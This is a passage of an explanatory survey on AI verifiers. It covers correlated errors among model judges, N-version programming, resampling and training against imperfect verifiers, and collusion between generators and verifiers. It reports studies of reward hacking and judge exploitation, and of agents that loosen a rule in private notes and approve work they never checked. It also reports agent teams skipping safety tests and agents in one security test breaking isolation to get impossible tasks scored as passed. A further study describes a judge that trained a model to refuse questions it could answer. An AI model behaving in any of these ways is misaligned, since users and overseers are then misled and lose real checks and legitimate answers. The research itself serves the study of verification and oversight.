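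One objection is that many of the sentence pairs have no clearly correct answer. The people who labelled them were almost evenly split on some. If the models all preferred a reasonable reading that slightly fewer people had chosen, this would count as a shared error. Ambiguity probably did contribute, since all nine models missed the most common human answer on 51 pairs, and 36 of those were in the most ambiguous third of the test. On average, 35% of people had chosen the answer the panel preferred.

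Ambiguity doesn't seem to explain most of the correlation, though. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli also tested the models on 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the task is to choose the better of two responses and the correct choice is fixed in advance. There the panel was worth 1.99 votes and scored 92.7%, while the best single model scored 95.5% and independent judges were predicted to score 99.5%. This shortfall of about 7 points from the prediction is probably a better guide to how much correlation reduces accuracy than the 22 points on the sentence pairs, because no panel could reliably predict which answer would narrowly win when people were evenly divided.

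The comparison with people has a related weakness. Kohli estimated that ten human votes on the same sentence pairs were worth 5.79 independent ones, and between 4.0 and 4.8 on two similar tests, compared with about 2.4 for the models' nine votes. The study had only the total votes for each answer, so Kohli drew ten labels at random from those totals and treated the people as interchangeable. The study also counted the most common human answer as correct, so the models could be wrong as a group but people could not, even when they disagreed with one another. The human figures are therefore too high to show how independent people's errors are when a question has a correct answer that most of them might miss.

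### A panel that beat its best member

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon (2026), in *SynthAVE*, had more success with a panel whose votes were nearly as redundant. They needed to check labels for 12,726 artificial product listings in Spanish, French, Italian and German. Each label classified a claim about the product, such as its colour, as supported by the listing's text, contradicted by it or neither. Seven models from different families judged every listing with three different prompts, for a total of 21 judge configurations.

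The errors of the panel's 21 verifier configurations had a mean correlation of 0.36, so their votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still scored 95.2%, compared with 92.1% for the best single configuration. Most of the benefit came from using different models. Errors were more correlated between prompts for the same model (0.53) than between models (0.34). With three votes, three models using one prompt each averaged 91.8%, while one model using three prompts averaged 89.9%.

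Scarinci and colleagues established the ground truth in a way that favours the panel. When the majority of judges agreed with the label the listing's generator had intended, the researchers accepted that label without human review. This settled 88.9% of cases, and an expert examined only the rest. If the majority and the intended label were both wrong in an accepted case, the panel would be scored as correct and any judge that correctly dissented would be scored as wrong.

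To estimate the size of this problem, an expert reviewed 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12. After adjusting for the mix of unanimous and divided votes, this implies that about 2% of the listings had a wrong label that the panel endorsed. Correcting these labels would lower the panel's score to about 93%. The best single configuration would have to be right on at least half of those listings to overtake the panel, which seems unlikely because most of the judges got them wrong. The panel's advantage is probably real, but its exact size, measured at 3.1 points, is uncertain.

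The two studies show that the effective number alone doesn't determine whether a panel will beat its best member. The result also depends on how much the members differ in accuracy and whether their shared errors reach a majority. If three of nine verifiers make the same mistake, the other six can outvote them, but if five do, the panel makes it too. An average of pairwise correlations can't distinguish panels in which only three members often make the same mistake from those in which five often do. Han cites a related 2026 proof by Josef Chen that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models in a group fail at once.

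### Independently written programs

In the 1970s and 1980s, software engineers similarly hoped that independently written programs would make software more reliable. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority result. This result should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Some safety systems used related ideas. The Airbus A310, for example, used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their results differed too much.

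*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such failures are independent. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every version had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

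The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, the versions' individual failure rates would have led to only about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one version. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Programmers at different universities also shared faults, so a single course or teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear, and suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than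 others.

Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming can be much less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, but not that it is useless. Their evidence came from one small program written by students. Some supporters of the method disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who work separately can still fail together. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input $x$. If two programmers are chosen at random and work independently, the chance that both programs fail on that input is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

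$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[\theta]\bigr)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term on the right is the rate that independence predicts, and the second is never negative. So the programs' failures are independent only if every input is equally likely to make a program fail. Suppose half of all programs fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. Independence predicts that two programs will both fail on 0.0025% of inputs, but the true figure is 0.25%, which is 100 times as high.

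Han's series model has the same mathematical form, with a verifier's false-accept rate on each wrong answer in place of the programmers' failure rate on each input. In this model, verifiers that don't communicate can still wrongly accept the same answers, so preventing communication isn't enough to make their errors independent.

Difficulty for the models is what matters, and it can differ from difficulty for people. Kohli controlled for how much people disagreed about each sentence pair, but this explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted if errors were independent. Some questions may be easy for people but mislead most models, and sorting questions by human disagreement would miss them.

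Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how much redundancy correlated failures would require. In one hypothetical case, programs failed on 0.02% of inputs on average, and the goal was a failure rate below one in a billion. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five versions would be enough, but allowing for variation in difficulty across inputs raised the number to 17. On inputs where more than half of all programs would fail, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong, as in the jury theorem when each voter does worse than chance.

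### Programs written by AI

Two recent studies repeated this kind of test with AI in place of human programmers. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. After they discarded solutions that failed a few basic tests, 88% of the remaining programs were fully correct on average. Majority voting among five programs raised this to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible improvement. Changing the prompt barely affected how often programs failed together.

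In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) reran Knight and Leveson's experiment with the original specification. AI coding agents using models from several companies wrote 48 versions of the program that passed the initial 200 tests. On a million random inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

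Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single versions to 131 for groups of three. But one version, which failed on 10,469 inputs, accounts for more than half of the single-version average, and the other two members of a group could usually outvote it.

Voting did little to correct the most common shared fault. When checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. About 68% of the groups of three versions never failed. The groups that did fail went wrong on an average of 416 inputs, close to the maximum of 419 for any group. So most groups either avoided the shared fault completely or had it in at least two of their three versions, which the third could not outvote.

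## What happens when outputs are selected or trained to pass the verifier?

A user can check a single answer with a verifier, or resample, which means having the generator answer repeatedly until something passes. A developer can also train the generator on the verifier's verdicts, so that it learns to produce answers that pass. Each of these uses selects more strongly for passing answers than the one before.

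Researchers usually measure a verifier's false-accept rate on single answers, averaged over the wrong answers the generator produces. Resampling gives the generator many chances per question to produce a wrong answer that passes, and training changes which wrong answers it produces. A low rate on single answers is therefore weak evidence that few errors will get through under resampling or training.

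### Resampling until something passes

Suppose the generator can't solve a question, and the verifier passes each of its wrong answers with probability 5%. The chance that none of $n$ independent draws passes is $0.95^n$. At least one wrong answer therefore passes 40% of the time within 10 draws and 92% of the time within 50, although the false-accept rate per answer is still 5%. The risk is smaller if the generator keeps repeating one wrong answer that the verifier always rejects, but then resampling is also less useful.

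Most users have some questions the generator can answer and some it can't. Suppose the generator is right half the time on 80 questions and never right on another 20. The verifier passes every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. The user takes the first answer that passes and gives up on a question after a fixed number of attempts.

| Draws allowed | Correct answers returned | Wrong answers returned | Returned answers that are correct |
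|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 3 | 93% |
| 5 | 74 | 8 | 90% |
| 50 | 76 | 22 | 77% |

Going from 5 draws to 50 adds two correct answers and 14 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, 50 draws are worse than not using the generator.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real programs. Language models wrote at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The benchmark's own tests acted as the verifier, and a much larger set of hidden tests supplied the ground truth. Programs that passed after more attempts were more likely to be wrong, because hard tasks take the most attempts. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even if computing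 was free. For some models the risk rose slowly, which made it worth allowing many more attempts when errors did little harm.

Weaker models' passing programs were also wrong more often than stronger models' were, and some weak models could not match what GPT-4o achieved in one attempt, however many times they tried. The higher error rate among weaker models' passing programs is compatible with the finding in *Variation in Verification* that verifiers miss more of a strong generator's errors. Strong models make fewer errors, so a smaller share of their passing answers is wrong, even if each error is more likely to pass.

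The verifiers in that study were tests written by people, which never rejected a correct program. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived a formula that also allows for false rejections. If $p$, $a$ and $r$ now describe a single question, the chance of returning a correct answer within $n$ draws is

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{s}\,\bigl(1-(1-s)^n\bigr), \qquad s = p(1-r) + (1-p)\,a,$$

where $s$ is the chance that any one draw passes. As $n$ grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the first becomes a ceiling. If the generator is right 2% of the time, and the verifier passes all correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, the ceiling is 29%. With few draws false acceptances matter less, since they lower the chance of returning a correct answer by at most $n$ times the false-accept rate. False rejections can lower it further.

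Questions with a low ceiling are common. In data that Iyengar analysed, Llama-3-8B solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If the problems had all been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced a correct answer to 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. AI judges would not reliably have caught the errors. On a similar test, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges.

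Iyengar used a small sample of answers with ground truth to choose the number of draws, the generators and the amount of checking. These choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best ones in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. The method still requires someone to supply the ground truth for the sample.

Picking the output that the verifier rates highest from a batch creates similar pressure. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small Qwen3 model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judge them itself. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points. When the judge chose from all 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the true success rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

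### Training on verdicts

In a common form of training, the generator writes several answers to each question, and training raises the probability of answers that pass the verifier and lowers the probability of those that fail. A wrong answer that passes earns the same reward as a correct one.

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 errors: 900 ordinary ones that pass the verifier 10% of the time and 100 convincing ones that pass 90% of the time. Ninety of each kind pass, so the false-accept rate is 18%. If the generator learns to imitate the errors that passed, half of its next 1,000 errors will be convincing, and the false-accept rate will be 50%. After another round it will be 82%, although the verifier has not changed. Convincing errors also make up a growing share of those that survive a series of checks, but there each check reduces the total number of errors, whereas here the generator keeps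 making new ones.

An imperfect verifier usually passes correct answers more often than wrong ones, so training on it can still improve a generator that is often right. The risk of rewarding wrong answers is greatest on questions where correct answers are rare.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied which of a verifier's blind spots a generator exploits first. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, with an AI judge's verdict as the only reward. Most of the judges accepted some kinds of empty answer that contained no mathematics. For each kind, the researchers multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, it began with the kind with the highest product. This was also the kind the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs, so testing the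 judge alone would often have pointed to the wrong flaw.

The model exploited the judges only on hard problems. The training compared each answer with the others in a group of eight, and if a share $q$ of answers passed, a passing answer received a weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

On hard problems, about 20% of answers passed at first, so each passing answer had a weight of 1.9 in training. On easy problems, about 64% passed, so the weight was 0.7. Each successful exploit therefore changed the model more when few other answers passed. Blocking the first flaw a model exploited gave little protection. In the two 300-step runs that tested this, the model exploited another flaw only 10 steps later in one and 20 steps later in the other.

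Lyu and colleagues had first taught the model to give these empty answers occasionally, because it almost never gave them unprompted. Control runs without this preparation showed no exploitation. The experiment is good evidence about which flaws training favours, but not about how often such exploitation arises in ordinary use.

Zhou trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics problems, without planting any flaws. The model judged its own answers without an answer key and learned to prefer those it had accepted. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%. The newly accepted wrong answers were neatly presented and often shorter, but their arithmetic was wrong. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed, and accuracy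 rose by about three points.

The pass rate can exceed accuracy only as far as the generator has errors to disguise:

$$\text{pass rate} - p = (1-p)\,a - p\,r \;\le\; 1-p.$$

Zhou kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning step by step, which left more room for a gap between the pass rate and accuracy. The gap can reach 80 points when accuracy is 20%, but only 16 when accuracy is 84%. When the model was allowed to reason, accuracy was 84% and the gap was 9 points. With a Gemma model instead of Qwen3, the pass rate rose without any gain in accuracy in only three of five runs.

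Similar pressure arises even when the model itself is unchanged. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote a generator's instructions to raise its score. Because the judge gave higher scores to explanations containing certain keywords, the optimiser had the generator open every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The judge also overfitted. After tuning on 15 code directories, it agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 code repositories.

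Some errors in a verifier do not spread to new questions through training. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model mostly memorised it for that question alone. On the training questions, the judge used to train a model accepted that model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points.

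A judge that wrongly rejects most answers in one category can train a model to refuse questions across that category. One strict judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On questions that were not in the training set, the model it trained then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model answered 94% of the refused questions correctly, so it had not forgotten the answers. Overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the problem, and a vote of five judges caused the same loss because they shared the tendency to reject these answers. False rejections may therefore matter more in training than in single checks, where the user loses only the rejected answer.

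### Would an unseen verifier notice?

Developers could keep one verifier out of training and watch whether its scores diverge from those of the verifier that supplies the rewards. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used this method successfully in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained models on open-ended medical and science questions. An AI verifier checked each answer against a checklist for that question. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the same items but were not used in training.

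When GPT-4o-mini was the training verifier, the scores it gave rose sharply, while those from a three-member panel not used in training levelled off. The share of items newly credited by GPT-4o-mini that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The panel can be wrong, but its agreement with human experts was in the range of experts' agreement with one another. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini also lost a quarter of its gains after peaking.

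In Zhou's experiment, judges that were not used in training accepted a larger share of wrong answers after it. The share rose from 57% to 77% for a larger Qwen3 judge, from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge, and from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge. The Qwen3 judge's rates on right and wrong answers imply that its overall pass rate rose from about 65% to 80%. To a developer without an answer key, this would have looked like an improvement, though none had happened. Requiring three judges from different families to accept each answer during training didn't help. The larger Qwen3 judge, which was not one of the three, then accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

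The results probably differ because Mahmoud and colleagues' panel was much stronger than the verifier it exposed, while Zhou's unseen judges shared many of the training judge's weaknesses. All of Zhou's judges read a proposed answer and decided whether it looked right. When the training judge had to write down its own answer before using the proposed one, its false-accept rate fell to 1.2%. Just telling it to recompute the answer left the rate at 72%.

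That method depends on a verifier that can solve the problem itself. The judge solved 93% of these problems when it could reason, while the generator, which could not, solved about 20%. On the programming problems, writing a solution first made the smallest judge less reliable, because most of its solutions were wrong. The method also needs a final answer that is easy to compare, which a proof or a report doesn't have.

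An unseen verifier that applies the same criteria can also miss faults in those criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel compared medical answers from a model trained with the stronger verifier with the original model's answers. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when it used the checklists, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when it did not. The trained model's answers covered more points but were longer, less relevant and less accurate. Most checklist items rewarded an answer for including something, and few penalised errors.

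Repeatedly using an unseen verifier also weakens the protection it provides. If developers train 20 versions of a model and release the one that the verifier rates highest, they are also selecting for flaws that it misses.

### Retraining the verifier

Another response is to keep training the verifier on the generator's newest errors. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that operate software through its screens, cites WebRL as a system that does this but describes robustness under sustained training as an open problem.

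*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) gives guarantees for a verifier that learns while the generator reacts to its verdicts. The verifier checks an argument step by step, and an expert then reveals where the first error was, if there was one. Suppose the verifier starts with 1,024 candidate rules for judging steps, one of which is perfect. If it follows the majority of the remaining rules and discards those that were wrong, each mistake eliminates at least half of them. It therefore makes at most 10 mistakes on any sequence of arguments, even if the generator is searching for arguments it will misjudge.

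Some of those 10 mistakes may be false acceptances. A verifier that must never accept a wrong step has to reject any step that even one remaining rule rejects. In the worst case, it makes 1,023 mistakes, all of them false rejections, before it finds the perfect rule. For some sets of rules, allowing one false acceptance reduces the total number of mistakes to one.

Balcan and colleagues then use such a verifier to improve a weak generator by resampling each step until one passes. They assume that on a share $\gamma$ of problems, the generator always has at least a probability $\alpha$ of producing a correct next step. If $\alpha$ is 20%, the generator alone might complete a ten-step argument correctly on one of these problems only once in ten million attempts. With a perfect verifier and up to 30 tries per step, it would fail to complete the argument at most 1.2% of the time.

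The verifier in the theorem has to be learned, so it can still make mistakes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, training produces a system for which

$$\Pr(\text{wrong argument}) \le \varepsilon_s, \qquad \Pr(\text{"I don't know"}) \le (1-\gamma) + \varepsilon_c + \varepsilon_s + \delta.$$

Here $\varepsilon_s$ and $\varepsilon_c$ depend on how many false acceptances and false rejections the verifier can make while learning, and they shrink as it trains on more problems. If the verifier never accepts a wrong step, $\varepsilon_s$ is zero.

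The guarantee requires a perfect rule among the candidates, new problems from the same source as the training problems, and either an expert who supplies correct verdicts during training or a complete list of the correct arguments for each training problem. The generator may change its next attempt after a rejection but must otherwise stay fixed, so the theorem covers resampling with feedback but not training the generator on verdicts. The limit on the verifier's total mistakes would still hold during such training if the expert kept correcting the verifier, but that isn't possible for work that no expert can judge.

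The theory also supports training the verifier on the generator's current outputs. If a verifier is trained only on a perfect verifier's past decisions, its training data includes no examples of how the generator behaves after a wrongful rejection. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which the generator often responds to such a rejection by proposing one particular wrong step that is essentially absent from the training data.

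### Limiting how strongly verdicts steer the generator

Developers can stop training before the generator has learned much about the verifier's weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to tell when to stop without a second verifier. They had the model write answers with the checklist in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without it. During training, this likelihood tracked the unseen panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 training steps of when those scores peaked. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising, so they didn't show when to stop.

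*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits how much the verifier steers the generator as it writes. The generator proposes a next step, and the method accepts it with a probability based on two scores, one for whether the step is correct and one for whether it is likely to lead to a correct answer. If the method rejects $C$ proposals in a row, it picks one of them at random, favouring those with higher scores. It then chooses the final answer by a vote across several complete solutions.

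If proposals have an average acceptance probability of $Z$, all $C$ fail with probability $(1-Z)^C$. Fadeeva and colleagues prove that the probability of choosing any given set of next steps differs from its ideal value by at most

$$B\,\frac{(1-Z)^C}{C},$$

where $B$ doesn't depend on $C$. If $Z$ is 30%, all proposals fail 17% of the time with a limit of five and 3% of the time with a limit of ten. In the experiments, which used a limit of five, this happened at about 46% of steps even with the weakest steering.

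This theorem defines the ideal using the scores, and its proof assumes that they are exact. The bound therefore limits the error from stopping after $C$ proposals, but not the error from following a mistaken verifier. Fadeeva and colleagues analyse imperfect scores separately, and also tested their method by adding random noise to the scores. Accuracy generally fell, but the method remained comparatively stable. However, random noise is a milder test than a generator that has learned to exploit the verifier.

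With a small Qwen2.5 generator and a larger verifier, the method averaged 63.1% accuracy at its best setting across five sets of reasoning problems, compared with 47.9% for a single unguided attempt. Beam search, which always keeps the partial solutions with the highest scores, averaged 46.0% when it used the correctness score alone. On two sets of problems outside the verifier's training domain, beam search got worse as it considered more candidates. The method's accuracy was 59.5% at the weakest of four steering strengths, peaked at the third and fell slightly at the strongest. Keeping some randomness in the choice of steps seems to have helped more than giving the verifier little influence.

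## Could the generator and the verifier collude?

A verifier protects its user only if it makes the check the user relies on. Suppose an AI verifier has to run a full set of tests before approving new payment software, and it approves a version that charges some customers twice. It may have run the tests but misread the billing rules in the same way as the generator, which is a shared error. It may have skipped the tests because feedback on its earlier verdicts had favoured approval. It may have left them to another reviewer, who left them to someone else. Or it may have skipped them on purpose, because releasing the software served a goal it shared with the generator.

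| | Did the verifier run the tests? | Why the bug got through | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error | Yes | Both systems misread the billing rules | A verifier with different weaknesses |
| Drift into mutual approval | No | Feedback had favoured approval | Rewarding the check instead of the verdict |
| Neglect | No | Each reviewer left the tests to another | Making one reviewer responsible |
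| Deliberate coordination | No | Both systems had a goal that the release served | Separating the systems, or adding rivals that would expose them |

Passing work without the required check counts as collusion even if neither system intends to deceive. Skipping the tests is therefore collusion for any of the three reasons, but a shared error is not, because the verifier did run the tests. The user can't tell which happened, because in both cases the software arrives approved with the bug still in it. A log of test runs would show that the verifier skipped the tests, but not why.

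The cause matters because a remedy for one problem can fail to fix another or make it worse. Stopping the generator and the verifier from communicating makes it harder for them to coordinate, but does nothing about an error they share. Adding reviewers makes it more likely that one of them will expose a deliberate scheme, but it also gives each reviewer more reason to leave the testing to the others.

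### Feedback that favours approval

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied how two AI agents that check each other's work come to approve it without checking it. It used an environment that Shi, Zhang and Yang built earlier that year. Over ten episodes, each agent repeatedly solves a task, such as analysing code or searching data, and then judges the other's answer. An agent may approve an answer only after receiving the complete log of the other's work. But the logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, and the agents can send each other only about 1,000. The complete log therefore never arrives, and the rule requires the agents to refuse every time.

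After each episode, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the truth, and each writes a private note that it can read later. Their instructions are to earn as many points as possible while following the rule. A verdict that matches the truth earns 10 points. If $p$ is the chance that the other agent's answer is correct, the expected points from a verdict are

$$\text{approve: } 10p, \qquad \text{refuse: } 10(1-p).$$

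Approving therefore earns more points on average than refusing whenever $p$ is above one half. The agents in the main experiment solved 87% of their tasks, so approving without the log earned 8.7 points on average and refusing earned 1.3. In most episodes, an agent that followed the rule was correctly told that its verdict was wrong.

A developer could try to fix this by penalising the approval of wrong work. Suppose a verdict that matches the truth now scores 1, a verdict that doesn't scores −1, and approving a wrong answer costs a further $\lambda$. Without the log, approving scores $p - (1-p)(1+\lambda)$ on average and refusing scores $(1-p) - p$. Refusing is better only if

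$$\lambda > \frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

The penalty has to exceed 1 if the other agent is right 60% of the time, about 11 at 87%, 36 at 95% and 196 at 99%. A more competent agent makes fewer errors, so the penalty applies less often and has to be larger to outweigh the points from correct answers. A fixed penalty can therefore stop working when the developer upgrades the models.

A verifier that approves everything has a false-accept rate of 100% and a verifier gain of zero, even if the generator is nearly always right. The user receives exactly what the generator produced, with a misleading mark of approval.

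Most of the models that Shi and colleagues had tested in this environment behaved in line with the incentive. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues used for comparison, the share of episodes in which both agents approved without the log ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. It was 82% for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved the most tasks. The five models that solved the most tasks averaged 77%, and the other five averaged 49%. This fits the idea that competent partners create a stronger pull towards approval, though ten models are too few to establish it.

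None of this requires an intent to deceive. In Luo and colleagues' own runs of Qwen3.6-27B, no agent approved without the log in the first episode, but by the sixth every agent had done so at least once. In Shi and colleagues' records for the same model, 98 of 100 agents wrote a private note loosening the rule before they first approved without the log. Agents that were still refusing approved in the next episode 64% of the time after such a note, and 11% of the time after other notes. The two agents didn't need to make an agreement, because each separately learned that it lost points by following the rule. Unlike in training a generator on verdicts, the model's weights stay the same and the lesson builds up in its memory.

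Luo and colleagues then trained Qwen3.6-27B with a reward that depends on whether the agent has the log. Without the log, refusing scores 0 and approving scores −1, whether or not the other agent's answer is correct. With the log, a right verdict scores 1 and a wrong one −1. Approving without the log now loses at every value of $p$, but an agent can still gain by obtaining the log and giving the right verdict. The training also rewarded agents for solving their own tasks, because a version trained without this reward got worse at them.

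On task sequences held out of training, joint approval without the log fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0%. The agents solved 86.5% of their tasks, compared with 87.0% before, a difference that could easily be chance. With an untrained partner, a trained agent approved without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent. The result held when the researchers reworded the rule or changed the message limit. Because the trained agents refused more often, they heard that a refusal was wrong more than three times as often as the untrained ones, but they rarely acted on it.

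The share of defective work that agents rejected rose from 25.0% to 70.4% after training, mostly because they learned to follow the rule rather than because they got better at finding errors. The figures combine episodes in which the log could not be sent with episodes in which it could. When the log could not be sent, the trained agents refused almost everything, whether it was right or wrong. When it could, the published percentages imply that they rejected 13 of 28 wrong answers, compared with 8 of 26 before training.

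That is still valuable if the rule is a good one. In the setting where the log could be sent, trained agents approved about as often as untrained ones once it had arrived, and less often without it. But the experiment covers only one environment, with two agents and a rule that a simple text comparison can enforce. The rule is also unusually hard to obey when the log can't be sent, because the agent has to refuse every time and the feedback usually marks its refusals as wrong. Luo and colleagues note that their method doesn't extend to rules whose evidence takes judgement to assess. Much of the work people would like AI to check involves such evidence.

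Users could also limit what the agents remember. Shi and colleagues found that this reduced mutual approval, though it also prevents agents from learning useful things from experience. Users would probably have to set these limits early. Luo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Joshua Cahyono in which agents that had begun approving unchecked work kept doing so after the incentive was gone and they had new partners.

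### Leaving the check to someone else

Larger groups bring a different problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine agents (a manager and eight programmers) running the same model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

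No software could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and treating even 27 people puts the average cost at $1,445. The agents had to choose between safety and savings, and the teams made choices that were much worse for patients. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and about 5 points or less for the two weaker models.

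The agents' transcripts suggest why. The Mythos teams were less likely than agents working alone to run the finished software on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Agents tended to stick to the part of the job the manager had given them. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders often fail to help in an emergency when other people are present.

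Adding verifiers did not reliably bring the teams back to the level of a single agent. The researchers required a reviewer to approve each part of the software before its programmer could finish. They tried dedicated reviewers, programmers who reviewed one another, and review by the manager. They also tried telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, and telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety, but neither instruction reliably closed the gap.

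Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, and it worked best when the manager first wrote down what a safe system had to do. On its own, that document had little effect on how often agents tested the software or noticed problems, but it seems to have made them more cautious in their own parts of the work.

This complicates the case for large panels of verifiers. A single reviewer who knows that nobody else will run the final test might run it 95% of the time. If five reviewers each run it only 30% of the time because they expect the others to, nobody runs it in 17% of cases, compared with 5% for the single reviewer.

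It is less clear how much of the gap comes from neglect. On the sepsis task, differences in testing the software, noticing harm and trying to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. But the researchers observed these behaviours without controlling them, so the figure doesn't establish cause. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to weigh readership against misinformation. The same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap on that task, which was not statistically significant. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task, had the smallest on this one, at 3 points. Single-agent tests are therefore a poor guide to how a team of the same model will behave, at least for the Claude models in this study.

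### Collusion in talk and in action

Deliberate coordination is the form of collusion people usually fear most, and there has been at least one serious case. In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to exchange messages. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and found, according to Luo and colleagues, that the agents were trying to get the test's scoring system to mark impossible tasks as passed. No person had told them to do this. However, the agents coordinated with one another, not with the scoring system.

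Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, looked for this kind of coordination in controlled experiments. Teams of agents shared out work, for example by dividing programming jobs or scheduling hospital patients. Each team had a joint score to maximise, so the researchers could calculate how far each agent fell short of the best choice open to it. The researchers gave two members of each team a private channel, without suggesting that the pair use it to favour themselves.

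The researchers measured words and actions separately. An AI judge rated the messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. For actions, the researchers compared the average number of points per person that the pair gave up with the average for the rest of the team. If the pair averaged 1 point and the others averaged 3, the pair's advantage was 2 points.

Across 19 models, the private channel raised the judge's rating by 0.51 on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval of −0.52 to 1.19 includes no effect and even a loss. Nakamura and colleagues call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan collusion in text but often don't act on it. Agents running Kimi-K2-Instruct gained little even when the researchers told them to favour each other and let them choose first, although better choices were available.

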